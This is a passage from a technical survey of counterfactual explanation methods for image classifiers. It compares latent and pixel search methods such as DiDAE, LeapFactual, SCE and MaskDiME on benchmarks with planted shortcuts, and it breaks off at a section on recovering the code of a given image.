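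*SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026), a more recent method, supports this conclusion with numbers. It searches the latent grid of Stable Diffusion 3 and measures distance there by adding up the differences between the values in the edited and original grids. To avoid noisy gradients, Zeid and Bender train a copy of the classifier that gives similar answers but responds more smoothly to small changes, and they use the copy's gradients to guide the denoising. A mask limits each edit to the areas already changing most, and a second edit of the same picture must avoid the areas the first one changed.

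One comparison kept the grid and changed only the source of the gradients. The edits were meant to change a classifier's prediction about blond hair. The comparison measured the non-adversarial rate, which is the share of successful edits that also change a smoothed classifier's prediction.

| Source of the gradient | Non-adversarial rate |
|---|---|
| Original classifier | 44.4% |
| Original classifier, averaged over noisy copies of the picture | 80.0% |
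| Smoothed copy | 86.7% |

The measure favours the smoothed copy because the classifier that checks the edits was trained similarly. But averaging, which does not use the copy, also gave a large improvement. When the search followed the original classifier's gradients, more than half of the successful edits failed the check, even though they all came from the same grid.

The earlier calculation with the generator's Jacobian helps explain why. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, while Stable Diffusion's grid has 4,096 numbers, so at any step the search cannot move in about 98% of the perpendicular pixel directions. That still leaves 4,096 directions, far more than the number of properties people would name in a picture, and most of these directions probably change local colour and texture. The decoder has to redraw almost any photograph accurately, so it must be able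 to produce these small changes, including adversarial patterns coarse enough to survive the compression.

The grid is still useful because it saves computation and removes the finest noise, and a pretrained model can handle large pictures. SCE-LITE-HQ used portraits of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to show that a hair-colour classifier associated blue eyes with blond hair. A method that had to shrink the portraits beforehand missed this association.

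### One direction for a whole data set

A diffusion autoencoder's semantic code gives the search fewer and broader directions. If the semantic code stays fixed, changing the noise code affects only details such as earrings or single strands of hair. Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, therefore search only the semantic code, and they need just one picture to find a direction that changes a classifier's answer on almost every picture in a data set. Their method works as follows:

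1. Encode a source picture, and keep its noise code fixed.
2. Make many small random changes to its semantic code. Decode each one, and record the classifier's score and the LPIPS distance from the source.
3. Train a small network, the proxy, to predict these two values from the semantic code.
4. Combine the two outputs into the usual objective and compute its gradient at the source picture's code. The gradient is the global direction $d$.
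5. For any other picture with semantic code $z$, decode $z+\alpha d$ for several values of $\alpha$ and keep the result with the best objective.

All the gradients come from the proxy, so the method needs only the classifier's scores. Unlike REVISE, it can explain a classifier that is available only through an online service.

On two sets of face images, single directions for smiling and age had flip rates between 96.0% and 97.5%. On CheXpert chest X-rays, the rates for five labels ranged from 74.7% for lung lesions to 91.4% for lung opacity. For one of the face sets, the autoencoder was trained on a different collection of portraits, so the method doesn't need the classifier's training images.

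A direction can have a high flip rate and still mix several semantic factors. Suppose the classifier's score is roughly linear in the code, $s(z)=w\cdot z+b$. Moving by $\alpha d$ then changes the score by $\alpha\,w\cdot d$, so any direction with $w\cdot d\neq0$ can change the answer for every picture, given a large enough step. For example, let the two coordinates of the code be hair and lipstick. If a classifier uses only hair, $w=(1,0)$, the direction $d=(1,5)$ can still change the answer for every picture, even though it changes lipstick five times as much as hair.

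The experiments are consistent with this. Sobieski and Biecek repeated the procedure for age with five different source pictures. The flip rate averaged 96.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. All five directions visibly altered the skin, but their effects on the eyes and chin varied.

The age direction was hard to name. It changed the skin and the area around the mouth in one woman's portrait, but mainly the upper lip in two men's portraits. Sobieski and Biecek suggest that this is related to moustaches, which may be more common in pictures of older people. The smile direction was easier to interpret because it mostly changed the lips and teeth.

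To get a wider range of edits, they also used the proxy's second derivatives, which give perpendicular directions along which the objective curves most strongly. For smiling, the three best directions had flip rates of 91.4%, 78.1% and 72.7%, and changed the cheeks and mouth in different ways. For age, the directions differed in their effects on skin, eyes and glasses.

Sobieski and Biecek then tried to separate the changes that mattered to the classifier from those that merely came along, by drawing a heat map. Take a path of $m$ pictures $x^1,\dots,x^m$ from the original $x$ to an edited picture $x'$. The value for pixel $i$ is

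$$A_i=\frac{x_i-x'_i}{m-1}\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\frac{f(x^{k+1})-f(x^k)}{x_i^{k+1}-x_i^k}.$$

In their smile example, the map highlighted the teeth and the tip of the nose and mostly left out a hair clip that had also changed. But the formula doesn't reliably distinguish changes the classifier uses from changes it doesn't. If a pixel changes by the same amount at each step, the denominator is always $(x'_i-x_i)/(m-1)$. The pixel's own change then cancels, leaving $A_i=f(x)-f(x')$. Every pixel that changes steadily gets this value, whether or not the classifier uses it. Differences within the map come from pixels that change unevenly along the path.

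The X-ray results also show how little researchers agree on what counts as a small change. One score compares the features that a separate network computes from the original and edited pictures. Sobieski and Biecek treat high similarity as good and report 0.78 to 0.88. Schrodi and colleagues use the same score but prefer low similarity, because they take it as a sign of a meaningful change.

### DiDAE: a frozen encoder and a dictionary of directions

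A foundation model, such as CLIP, is a large model trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) builds an image editor around such a model. The method, DiDAE, keeps the encoder $\Phi$ frozen and trains only a diffusion decoder to reconstruct an image $x$ from its embedding $\Phi(x)$ and a noise code. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) extended the method in October.

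Because the encoder never changes, classifiers of the same kind of picture can share one set of directions, while StylEx needs a new generator for each classifier. But StylEx's generator learned from the classifier to draw the spots on diseased leaves, and DiDAE's decoder gets no such training. If CLIP's embedding leaves out such a detail, the detail stays in the noise code, where DiDAE's edits can't target it.

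DiDAE edits an embedding using a dictionary, which is a list of directions $v_1,v_2,\dots$. Each direction $v_k$ has a coefficient $c_k$ that measures how much of that direction a picture contains. Bender and colleagues describe three ways to make a dictionary.

When people have labelled the training pictures, orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds perpendicular directions whose coefficients follow the labels. Let each row of $Z$ be the embedding of one picture, with the average subtracted, and let the same row of $S$ hold its labels. The directions are the columns of the matrix $\Omega$ that solves

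$$\min_{\Omega}\|Z\Omega-S\|_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Omega^{\top}\Omega=I.$$

If $Z^{\top}S=U\Sigma V^{\top}$ is a singular value decomposition, the solution is simply $\Omega=UV^{\top}$.

Without labels, one can take the singular vectors of $Z$ itself, the perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary most. On computer-drawn pictures of a square on a plain background, this recovered the brightness of the square and of the background but mixed the square's horizontal and vertical positions. The amount of variation doesn't determine how to divide the two positions between two directions, which is the rotation problem from Locatello and colleagues' theorem.

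The remaining option is a sparse autoencoder, which learns more directions than the embedding has numbers but uses only a few of them for any one picture. For ordinary photographs, Bender and colleagues used a public dictionary of 6,144 directions for CLIP's 768-number embedding.

The edit itself is a single addition,

$$z'=z+(c'_k-c_k)\,v_k,$$

where $c'_k$ is the new coefficient. The decoder then draws $z'$ with the original noise code. (How to find that code is a question of inversion, which a later section covers.)

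### How far should an edit go?

The January and October versions answer this differently, and the change affects what a flip means.

To explain a particular classifier, DiDAE first approximates its score by a linear function of the embedding, $w\cdot z$ (leaving out a constant). In January, Bender and Morik moved along $v_k$ by

$$\delta_k=-\frac{2\,w\cdot z}{w\cdot v_k}.$$

The new score is $w\cdot z+\delta_k\,w\cdot v_k=-w\cdot z$, so the edit always flips the approximate classifier, even along directions it barely uses. For example, if a picture has a score of 1, and $w\cdot v_k$ is 1 for a hair direction and 0.01 for a lighting direction, the hair edit has length 2 and the lighting edit has length 200. The lighting edit would probably produce an image far from any real picture, and flipping the score this way would not show that the classifier normally relies on lighting.

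The October version instead moves the coefficient to the smallest or largest value it takes in a set of validation pictures. Edits can now fail to change the classifier's prediction, which makes the successful ones more informative. The limit applies to one coefficient at a time, so the resulting combination of coefficients may still be unlike that of any real picture, as Bender and colleagues acknowledge.

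Changing one factor at a time also causes a problem when a classifier uses two. Bender and colleagues trained a hair-colour classifier on portraits in which nearly all the blond people were women, and it learned to use both hair and gender. Edits that changed only the hair flipped the classifier's answer about half the time, because gender still supported the original answer. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the classifier ignores hair.

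### Ranking directions by what they do to the classifier

With thousands of directions, nobody can inspect every edit. The October version therefore looks for the directions that matter to a given classifier:

1. Approximate the classifier's score by a weighted sum of dictionary coefficients, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. The directions that still have a weight are the candidates.
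2. For each picture and candidate, calculate whether the largest allowed edit would flip this approximation. If not, skip it.
3. Decode the remaining edits and run the real classifier on the resulting pictures.
4. Encode each edited picture again, and check that the intended coefficient moved the right way.
5. Rank the directions by the number of edits that pass both checks, called verified flips.

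Decoding takes most of the time, but it changes the ranking considerably. In one experiment, Bender and colleagues selected the training pictures for a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats so that a direction for water jets separated the two classes. This direction ranked first, with 444 flips in the approximation, 109 with the real classifier and 92 verified. A direction that an automatic naming program had called "hertfordshire" ranked second in the approximation, with 309 flips, but had only four verified flips.

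The water-jet result confirms that the ranking can recover a planted shortcut. But the test was fairly easy, because Bender and colleagues planted the shortcut with the dictionary's own water-jet direction. Real shortcuts may be spread over several directions.

### Freight cars and railway tracks

To study a shortcut that nobody had planted, they used a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. The classifier was a linear layer, trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on top of Meta's vision model DINOv3. The dictionary and decoder used CLIP, so the classifier and the editor had different encoders.

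A direction named "bin" ranked first, followed by "tracks" (40 verified flips) and graffiti. Earlier work had identified graffiti as a false cue for freight cars, but the tracks shortcut was new.

Researchers usually interpret a direction by looking at the pictures in which it is most active. On these photographs, this mainly revealed a direction for trains in general, which doesn't help distinguish kinds of railway car.

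The directions were named with CLIP-Dissect, a program that measures how well each word matches each picture in a set. It picks the word whose matches most closely follow the direction's activity across the pictures. The word therefore describes what tends to appear in those pictures, which may differ from what changes when an image is edited along the direction. In the edits, the "bin" and "travelling" directions both changed the body of the railway car, which is legitimate evidence about its type. The "tracks" direction produced a central view down a receding track rather than rails in general. Often there was no car at all, and the classifier labelled the empty track a freight car.

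People could see this only by comparing pictures from before and after the edit, and even these comparisons were imperfect, because many of the edits meant to add tracks rearranged the whole scene instead. Bender and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the decoder has to jump between separate groups of photographs, which would be the gap problem described in the section on mathematics.

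They used counterfactual knowledge distillation to repair the classifier. A person, here the paper's first author, looks at the edits and decides whether a direction changes the class itself or only a false cue. If it changes only a false cue, the edited pictures go into the training set with their original labels, and the classifier trains again. One round on the tracks direction raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. This is the unweighted average of the accuracies for four groups: freight and passenger cars, each with and without tracks.

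The 0.8-point improvement is too small to show much. Before the repair, the classifier misclassified only one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Correcting the freight car alone would raise the average by 0.9 points, and correcting the passenger car would raise it by 1.5, so one photograph could account for the improvement. The labels are also questionable. If an edit turns a passenger car into an empty track, the new training picture keeps the label "passenger car" although it contains no car. An automatic check removes edits that look too different from the data, but an empty track may well pass it.

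Other classifiers improved more after repair. On the fireboat task, average group accuracy rose from 95.5% to 98.1%. Most of the improvement was on pictures without a water jet, as expected if the classifier had stopped relying on the jet. On a task with crocodiles and lizards, where the shortcut was the animals' surroundings, accuracy rose from 57% to 64%.

### Does a direction contain the whole factor?

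On the hair-colour task, Bender and colleagues removed a single gender direction from CLIP's embedding and retrained a linear classifier. This eliminated 22.6% of the remaining error in average group accuracy, while training on DiDAE's edits eliminated 70.6%. They attribute the difference to the model spreading a concept redundantly over several directions. Moving along one direction can be enough to change the image visibly, but others still carry information about the same factor.

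Another comparison suggests that a direction's meaning varies from picture to picture. For an ordinary image classifier on the same task, judging every edit separately eliminated 32.7% of the remaining error. Having a person give each direction a single verdict took much less work but eliminated only 20.9%. On the computer-drawn squares, one verdict per direction worked just as well as judging every edit. How well the single verdict works therefore depends on how cleanly the dictionary separates the factors.

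### Where the speed comes from

Bender and colleagues describe DiDAE as up to 2,000 times faster than the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, which they call the best existing method. The Explorer is a gradient search from the same group and the predecessor of SCE-LITE-HQ. The 2,000-fold speedup was on the 64-by-64-pixel images of squares, where DiDAE produced 47.8 counterfactuals per second and the gradient search about 0.02. On faces, DiDAE produced 14.3 per second, roughly 700 times as many as the gradient search. With a larger latent diffusion model for tissue samples, it was 17 times faster.

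DiDAE saves time mostly by not using gradients. It calculates the edit directly and runs the decoder once, while the gradient search makes hundreds of backward passes. An ordinary diffusion autoencoder with one direction per classifier was slightly faster than DiDAE on the squares and faces, and about three times as fast on the tissue samples. These figures exclude the time to train the decoder, although Bender and colleagues provide a ready-to-use one for ordinary photographs.

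### Naming the concepts first

The directions in DiDAE's dictionaries are unlabelled, so people have to work out what each one means. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (July 2026) instead uses a concept bottleneck model, which predicts the label only from concepts named in advance. For a blackbird, these might include the colours of the beak and wings. The model guides the diffusion process, so a person can describe the edit by the concepts whose predictions changed.

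Bottleneck models usually learn their concepts from labelled pictures. Labelling can be expensive, and a specialist subject may need an expert to do it. CelebA has 40 labels for each of about 200,000 portraits, or about 8 million in total, but none of them covers hair length, so a bottleneck model trained on these labels could not identify a change in it.

The model may also predict a named concept from the wrong part of the picture. Its lipstick concept could partly track gender, like the lipstick score in Counterfactual Attacks, so someone still has to check the edited picture to see whether the lips changed.

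## Tests with known shortcuts, and comparisons with pixel search

When a search adds both blond hair and lipstick to a face, the classifier may be responding to lipstick, or the generator may have learned to draw the two together. The edited picture looks the same in both cases. Researchers can learn more if they plant a shortcut in the classifier's training data, so that they know roughly what the classifier uses, and then check what the edits change.

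### Two hair-colour classifiers and one generator

Joshi and colleagues ran such a test in the xGEM paper. They trained two classifiers to distinguish black from blond hair in CelebA portraits. They trained the first on all faces with either hair colour, and the second on only black-haired men and blond women, so that it could use gender as a shortcut. On the same validation pictures, the first was 99.3% accurate and the second 91.6%.

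They applied the latent search to both classifiers and used a separate network to check whether the edited face had a different gender from the original. They had adjusted this network to have the same error rate for black-haired and blond people, since a change of hair might otherwise have affected its output.

| Original picture | Gender changed, classifier trained on all faces | Gender changed, biased classifier |
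|---|---|---|
| Black-haired men | 45.5% | 77.2% |
| Black-haired women | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Blond men | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Blond women | 4.8% | 50.2% |
| All | 17.0% | 43.2% |

Both searches used the same generator, so the extra 26 percentage points in the last row must come from the classifier. The effect is clearest for blond women, whose apparent gender changed ten times as often with the biased classifier. The edits found with that classifier also tended to alter the background more than the hair.

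The 17.0% is harder to interpret. Joshi and colleagues treat the first classifier's training data as unbiased, but the averages in their results imply that only about 6% of the blond people in it were men, compared with 52% of the black-haired people. A classifier trained on this data could use a masculine face as weak evidence against blond hair and still be right 99.3% of the time. If this one did, the 17.0% shows a mild reliance on gender.

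A generator trained on such pictures would also have been trained on few blond men, so few of its codes would produce them. A path from black hair to blond would then tend to end at a woman's face even if the classifier did not use gender. Both explanations predict that black-haired men should change most often, and they account for roughly 14.5 of the 17 points.

The results for blond men suggest that the generator is at least partly responsible. Under either explanation, if making their hair black affects their apparent gender at all, it should make them look more masculine. Yet with both classifiers, about one in seven came out as a woman. A likely cause is that the generator had already turned some of these men into women when it reconstructed their portraits, before the search began. The network used to judge gender may also have misclassified some of the generated images.

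Decoding the starting codes without editing them would measure how often reconstruction changes gender. Another control would be a third classifier, trained on equal numbers of men and women for each hair colour. If edits made for this classifier still changed gender, the generator would probably be the cause.

A developer usually has only one classifier to explain, so only one column of such a table. Joshi and colleagues propose calling a classifier confounded when the share of changed faces exceeds some threshold, but a sensible threshold depends on the generator. The share can also be too low. In DiVE's similar test with smiles, the edits changed gender far less often than expected from the classifier's measured bias.

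### LeapFactual and the features that go with a label

*LeapFactual* (2025) attributes mixed edits to how ordinary generators store information. Suppose a code is $z=m(c,r)$, where $c$ stands for the features of the class and $r$ for everything else. For a handwritten digit, $c$ is which digit it is and $r$ is the handwriting style. An ordinary VAE or GAN spreads both over the whole code, so changing $z$ usually alters the style along with the digit.

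A conditional generator receives the class as a separate input, so its code needs to hold only $r$. One can then change the class and keep the code. But such a generator has no gradual path between classes, and each new classifier needs a new generator.

LeapFactual connects the two arrangements by flow matching. Training works on the codes of an existing generator:

1. Encode a training picture as $z_1$, and record the label $c=f(x)$ that the classifier gives it.
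2. Draw a noise vector $z_0$ from a normal distribution and a random time $t$ between 0 and 1, and take a point near $z_t=(1-t)z_0+tz_1$.
3. Train a network $v$ to predict the direction from noise to code by minimising $\|v(t,z_t,c)-(z_1-z_0)\|^2$.

To explain a picture, the method follows $v$ backwards from the picture's code, using the current label. This step, called lifting, should remove the class features. Landing then follows $v$ forwards with the target label and adds the new class features. Shortened steps blend the two classes, so the method repeats lifting and landing, checking the classifier each time, until the label changes. According to a theorem in the paper, with optimal training, lifting loses exactly the class information that the label supplies.

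An optional last stage, called injection, makes the landing step longer than the lifting step. This pushes the picture past the classifier's boundary, towards typical members of the target class. The researchers call the results reliable counterfactuals.

LeapFactual compared its method with a gradient search that used the same VAE, on a version of MNIST with measured stroke properties. The gradient search reached the target label for 82.8% of digits, a conditional generator for 94.2%, and LeapFactual for 98.7%, or 99.1% with injection. The average relative error in stroke thickness was 17% for the gradient search and 8% for LeapFactual. Injection reduced similarity somewhat, raising the error in the digit's area from 17% to 23%.

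LeapFactual needs only a classifier's labels, so it can also explain classifiers that supply no gradients. The researchers tested this on StyleGAN3 faces, with CLIP standing in for a person who sorts faces into "smiling" and "not smiling". After 20 leaps, 99.3% of the faces had the target label. Their mean LPIPS distance from the originals was 0.18, compared with 0.56 for random pairs of faces.

However, the flow learns nothing about the classifier except its labels. Two classifiers could give every training picture the same label, one by using hair and the other by using lipstick. They would supply identical training data, so LeapFactual would learn the same flow for both, and the edits for the two classifiers could differ only in when they stop. The method's "class information" is everything that goes with the label in the pictures, whether or not the classifier uses it. A gradient search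 can also mix hair and lipstick, but its steps depend on which of them the classifier responds to.

The results on galaxy photographs show a different use for the method, as a source of training data. A classifier trained on a fifth of the data was right 81.1% of the time. Adding ordinary LeapFactual edits, labelled with their target classes, reduced this to 79.7%, while adding the injected ones raised it to 82.4%. The ordinary edits stop near the classifier's own boundary and may not yet show the target class, so some of their labels are probably wrong. Injected edits make better training pictures because they move beyond the classifier's mistakes, but a developer looking for faults needs to see those mistakes. The researchers expect the method to help identify shortcuts and leave that to future work.

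### A benchmark with planted shortcuts

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, built several tests around shortcuts they knew about:

- In one set of portraits, a mark resembling a copyright tag appears in the corner and tends to go with smiling.
- In computer-drawn pictures of a square, the brightness of the square should decide the label, but the brightness of the background goes with it and is easier to learn.
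- In a set of tissue samples, all the malignant ones come from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

Their main check on an edit uses a second network, trained from different random starting weights to reproduce the classifier's predictions. The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful edits that also change this network's prediction. Unlike the independently trained model in Dombrowski and colleagues' check, this network should learn the same shortcut as the classifier, but it is less likely to share a weakness to a particular pattern of noise.

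The other important score, gain, is the share of the classifier's error that counterfactual knowledge distillation eliminates. Here, a simulated user who knows the right answers replaces the person. If accuracy on test pictures without the shortcut rises from 60% to 80%, for instance, the error falls from 40% to 20%, so the gain is 50%.

The table gives both scores for four methods, each used to explain a ResNet-18 classifier. DiME and ACE steer or filter the search with a diffusion model, as described below, and FastDiME is a faster version of DiME. Bender and colleagues introduced SCE, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, in the same paper.

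| Method | Tagged portraits: non-adversarial | Gain | Squares: non-adversarial | Gain | Tissue: non-adversarial | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 55.9% | 37.8% | 100% | 0.0% | 29.2% | 7.0% |
| DiME | 12.4% | 3.0% | 28.4% | 9.3% | 44.6% | −3.8% |
| FastDiME | 14.8% | 8.3% | 36.7% | −3.3% | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| SCE | 100% | 69.6% | 96.1% | 93.4% | 100% | 22.0% |

A high flip rate was a poor measure of a method's success. DiME changed the classifier's answer for 88.5% of the tagged portraits, but only about one in eight of those edits also changed the imitator's answer. On portraits without a tag, the same method had a non-adversarial rate of 91% for smiles, so tests on ordinary smiles are a poor guide to how well a method reveals a shortcut. The non-adversarial rate can also mislead, because it covers only the pictures whose label the method changed. ACE scored 100% on the squares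 but changed the label of only 3.4% of the pictures.

As with SCE-LITE-HQ, the non-adversarial rate probably favours SCE, because SCE searches with a smoothed imitator much like the one used to judge the result. SCE also leads on gain, which is less open to this objection. When Bender and colleagues replaced the ResNet with a vision transformer on the tagged portraits, SCE's gain fell to 30.9% but was still almost twice ACE's.

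### The October 2026 rerun

All four methods in the 2025 comparison work on pixels. Bender and colleagues added latent methods in their October 2026 paper on DiDAE, their editor that moves along named directions in a foundation model's embedding. They repeated three of the tests but changed the portrait shortcut to link blond hair to gender. They also included an ordinary diffusion autoencoder, which has one edit direction per classifier.

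| Method | What it edits | Squares: non-adversarial | Gain | Blond hair: non-adversarial | Gain | Tissue: non-adversarial | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | Pixels | 32.7% | 69.1% | 19.9% | 16.0% | 53.2% | −3.9% |
| FastDiME | Pixels | 41.1% | 66.3% | 28.5% | 13.1% | 38.4% | 15.3% |
| SCE | Pixels | 93.4% | 90.6% | 96.5% | 23.4% | 78.9% | 22.2% |
| Diffusion autoencoder | Semantic code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.4% | 5.0% | 63.3% | 12.5% |
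| DiDAE | Embedding | 84.3% | 77.0% | 82.7% | 35.5% | 61.7% | 35.0% |

The latent methods had both the highest and the lowest gain, so editing a semantic code is evidently not enough by itself to ensure a high gain. DiDAE had the highest gain on hair and tissue, while the diffusion autoencoder changed no labels on the squares. Bender and colleagues attribute this failure to the autoencoder's fixed step size and its lack of any limit based on the data.

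DiDAE may also lead on hair because its directions for faces came from CelebA's attribute labels, which identify properties that the other methods had to discover. The tissue comparison is fairer because DiDAE's directions there came from unlabelled images. But its tissue result is an average over four runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, and SCE had only one run.

The benchmark's results also depend on its set-up. DiME's gain on the squares was 9.3% in 2025 and 69.1% in 2026, and FastDiME's went from slightly below zero to 66.3%. The two papers measure accuracy somewhat differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change. In the rerun, DiME produced a non-adversarial flip for only 8% of the squares. A few good examples may be enough to repair a classifier of such simple pictures, so a high gain on the squares doesn't show that most of the edits were good.

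The rerun also revealed a weakness in the non-adversarial rate. SCE scored 96.5% on blond hair, but a random selection of its edits included many faces covered in masks and textures that no photograph would show. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data would pass their check. They therefore rely first on gain, which such a pattern should not improve, and then on sixteen randomly chosen portraits printed with every method's edits.

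### How pixel methods avoid noise

Papers on diffusion models often also call a partly noised picture a latent state. DVCE and DiME change this kind of state, but it has a value for every pixel, so they work in pixel space.

DVCE takes its direction from a robust classifier, whose gradients tend to follow visible structure. According to *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026), DVCE starts from a partly noised copy of the picture and draws a cone around the gradient of the classifier under study. If the robust classifier's gradient lies outside the cone, the method projects it onto the cone. The edit therefore follows visible structure as far as the classifier under study allows. However, Schrodi and colleagues' test suggested that the pictures may explain the robust classifier instead of the one under study.

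DiME, which does not use a robust classifier, fully denoises the current state before computing each classifier gradient, so its computation grows with the square of the number of steps. FastDiME saves time by estimating the clean image in a single step.

ACE changes the picture much as an adversarial attack would, except that the picture goes through noising and denoising before it reaches the classifier. If $D$ is that process, the gradient for the pixels is

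$$\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(D(x)),y'\big)=J_D^{\top}g,$$

where $g$ is the classifier's gradient at the denoised picture and $J_D$ is the matrix of derivatives of $D$. A good denoiser removes changes that look like noise, so $J_D$ has small singular values in those directions and the gradient loses most of its noisy part. A latent search gets a similar benefit from the generator's Jacobian. ACE gets it without a latent code, and afterwards restores the original pixels in parts of the picture that should not have changed.

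SCE uses the same filter but restores the original pixels at every step. Like SCE-LITE-HQ, it keeps a second edit of the same picture from repeating the first.

Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, limit each step of a DiME-like search to the pixels that currently matter most to the classifier:

1. Add noise to the original $x$, stopping well short of pure noise.
2. Compute the classifier's gradient on the current clean estimate, and mark the 5% or 10% of pixels where it is largest. This is the mask $M^z$. A smaller mask $M^x$ keeps only the strongest part of it.
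3. Inside $M^z$, take a guided denoising step. Outside it, use the original picture with the amount of noise that belongs to that step.
4. Estimate a clean picture $\hat x$, and form the next one as $M^x\odot\hat x+(1-M^x)\odot x$. This keeps the original pixels outside the smaller mask.
5. Recompute both masks and repeat.

The method runs more than 30 times faster than DiME. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from the same university, cuts the time by another factor of three. It stays at one noise level and repeatedly refines the same noisy picture, using a network that predicts the clean picture in a single step. It uses one mask that only grows, so that a half-finished change isn't abandoned, and a second, softer mask that controls what becomes visible.

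After the first step, FiRe sets the strength of each update by

$$\eta_k=\eta\,\frac{k}{K-1}\left[\frac{P-p}{P}\right]_+,$$

where $k$ counts the updates up to a maximum of $K$, $p$ is the classifier's current probability for the target class, and $P$ is the probability at which the search stops. Halfway through, with $p$ at half of $P$, the update has a quarter of its full strength. This gives hard pictures a stronger push late in the search and avoids overdoing easy ones. FiRe made 1,000 edits of small portraits in 6.4 minutes, so working on pixels need not be slow. Besides faces, Zeng and colleagues applied it to removing pacemakers from chest X-rays, where the pacemaker is a shortcut.

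CounterFlow edits a picture without searching. It learns a flow that turns a picture of one class into a picture of another directly in pixel space, which avoids the losses of encoding and decoding. It uses a VAE's codes only during training, to pair each picture with a similar one from the target class. The flow learns what to change from these pairs, so if the nearest blond match for a black-haired man is usually a woman, it will learn to change gender as well.

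| Method | What changes during the edit | Main aid to realism |
|---|---|---|
| DVCE | Noised full-size picture | Diffusion model and robust classifier |
| DiME | Noised full-size picture | Diffusion model |
| ACE, SCE | Picture | Diffusion model as a filter, and masks |
| MaskDiME, FiRe | Noised full-size picture | Trained denoiser, and masks from the classifier's gradient |
| CounterFlow | Picture | Flow between classes |
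| LDCE | Compressed grid | Diffusion model and gradient filter |
| LeapFactual | VAE or GAN code | Generator and flow between noise and codes |
| DiDAE | Foundation-model embedding | Diffusion decoder |

### Latent space, image prior or mask?

Most of the improvement over plain pixel search seems to come from the image prior, meaning whatever the diffusion model or generator has learned about realistic pictures. Bender and colleagues tested this in 2025 by removing one part of SCE at a time, on the pictures of squares:

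| Version of SCE | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| Without the diffusion model | 48.5% | 41.4% | 32.8% |
| Without masks and sparsity penalty | 100% | 93.6% | 68.7% |
| Without smoothed classifier | 2.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Without blocking earlier changes | 98.0% | 89.0% | 89.9% |

Every version searches pixels, so a latent code can't explain the rise in the non-adversarial rate from 41.4% to 96.1%. Farid and colleagues had earlier found that searching the compressed grid without the diffusion model produces only imperceptible changes. The latent space and the prior are harder to separate in a VAE or a GAN, because the short code and the decoder together form the prior.

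The smoothed classifier matters too, because without it SCE hardly changed any labels, even with the diffusion prior still in place. The squares are much simpler than photographs, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over.

A mask mainly reduces unnecessary changes. Guo and colleagues measured this on CelebA smiles by varying only the mask, using the same diffusion model and guidance strength throughout. Without a mask, the average edit changed 5.7 labelled attributes. A fixed mask reduced this to 3.0, and masks recomputed at every step reduced it to about 2.7. The flip rate was almost 100% in every case, so the extra changes were not needed to change the label.

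The Fréchet Inception Distance fell from 15.9 without a mask to 4.2 with a fixed one and 0.7 with the adaptive ones, but this exaggerates the improvement in realism because a masked edit keeps most of the photograph's original pixels. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Modifying the measure to compare the edits with different photographs reduces it. MaskDiME's distance is less than a quarter of DiME's by the standard measure (0.71 against 3.17), but about two thirds by the modified one (3.29 against 4.89).

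Another score in the same comparison rewards edits that preserve the correlations in the training data. This can penalize the edits that best reveal a shortcut. If a classifier uses only hair, the best explanation changes only hair, but it would lose points for not also changing the lipstick that usually goes with it.

Latent-space methods can also use masks. *CLEAR* (2026), for example, uses a flow on latent codes and concentrates its changes in regions that matter for the target class.

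Published comparisons of pixel and latent methods seldom isolate the effect of the search space. In Guo and colleagues' results for turning chestnut horses into zebras, the latent method LDCE changed the label in 81% to 88% of cases, depending on the version, while the pixel methods DVCE and MaskDiME changed it in 58% and 99.7%. These results show that a pixel method can match or beat a latent one. But most of the figures come from earlier papers, and the methods also differ in their diffusion models, guidance and masks, so the gaps cannot be attributed to the search space alone.

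A semantic code may have an advantage when the shortcut affects the whole picture. A mask that covers a tenth of the pixels suits a copyright tag, but not the overall colour of a tissue sample. Bender and colleagues point out that SCE has a related problem, because it separates features by location and cannot separate two that overlap. In their rerun, SCE had the higher gain on the squares, where the shortcut and the true feature occupy different pixels, and DiDAE had the higher gain on hair and gender, which overlap in a face. A fairer test would give both methods the same diffusion model and withhold the gender labels from DiDAE.

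## Recovering the code of a given image

A pixel search starts from the photograph that someone wants explained. Most latent searches start from a reconstruction, the picture that the generator returns for an estimated code, and treat it as if it were the photograph. This is safe only under three conditions:

- Coverage: there is a code $z$ for which $G(z)$ is close to the original image $x$.
- Recovery: the inversion method finds such a code.
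- Editability: small moves from that code change the picture in sensible ways.

If a generator cannot produce images of people, no inversion method will find a good code for a photograph of a person. An image that the generator itself produced must have a code, but the method may fail to find it. Even a code that reconstructs the image perfectly doesn't ensure sensible edits, because edits depend on the derivatives of $G$ at the code and a perfect reconstruction only shows that the value of $G$ there is right.

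In a made-up example, the generator $G(t)=(\sin t,\,\sin 2t)$ traces a figure eight. The codes $t=0$ and $t=\pi$ both decode exactly to the crossing point $(0,0)$. Increasing the code slightly moves the image in the direction $(1,2)$ from $t=0$ and $(-1,2)$ from $t=\pi$. A search can therefore find different edits of the same image depending on which exact code it starts from.

### Estimating the code of a photograph

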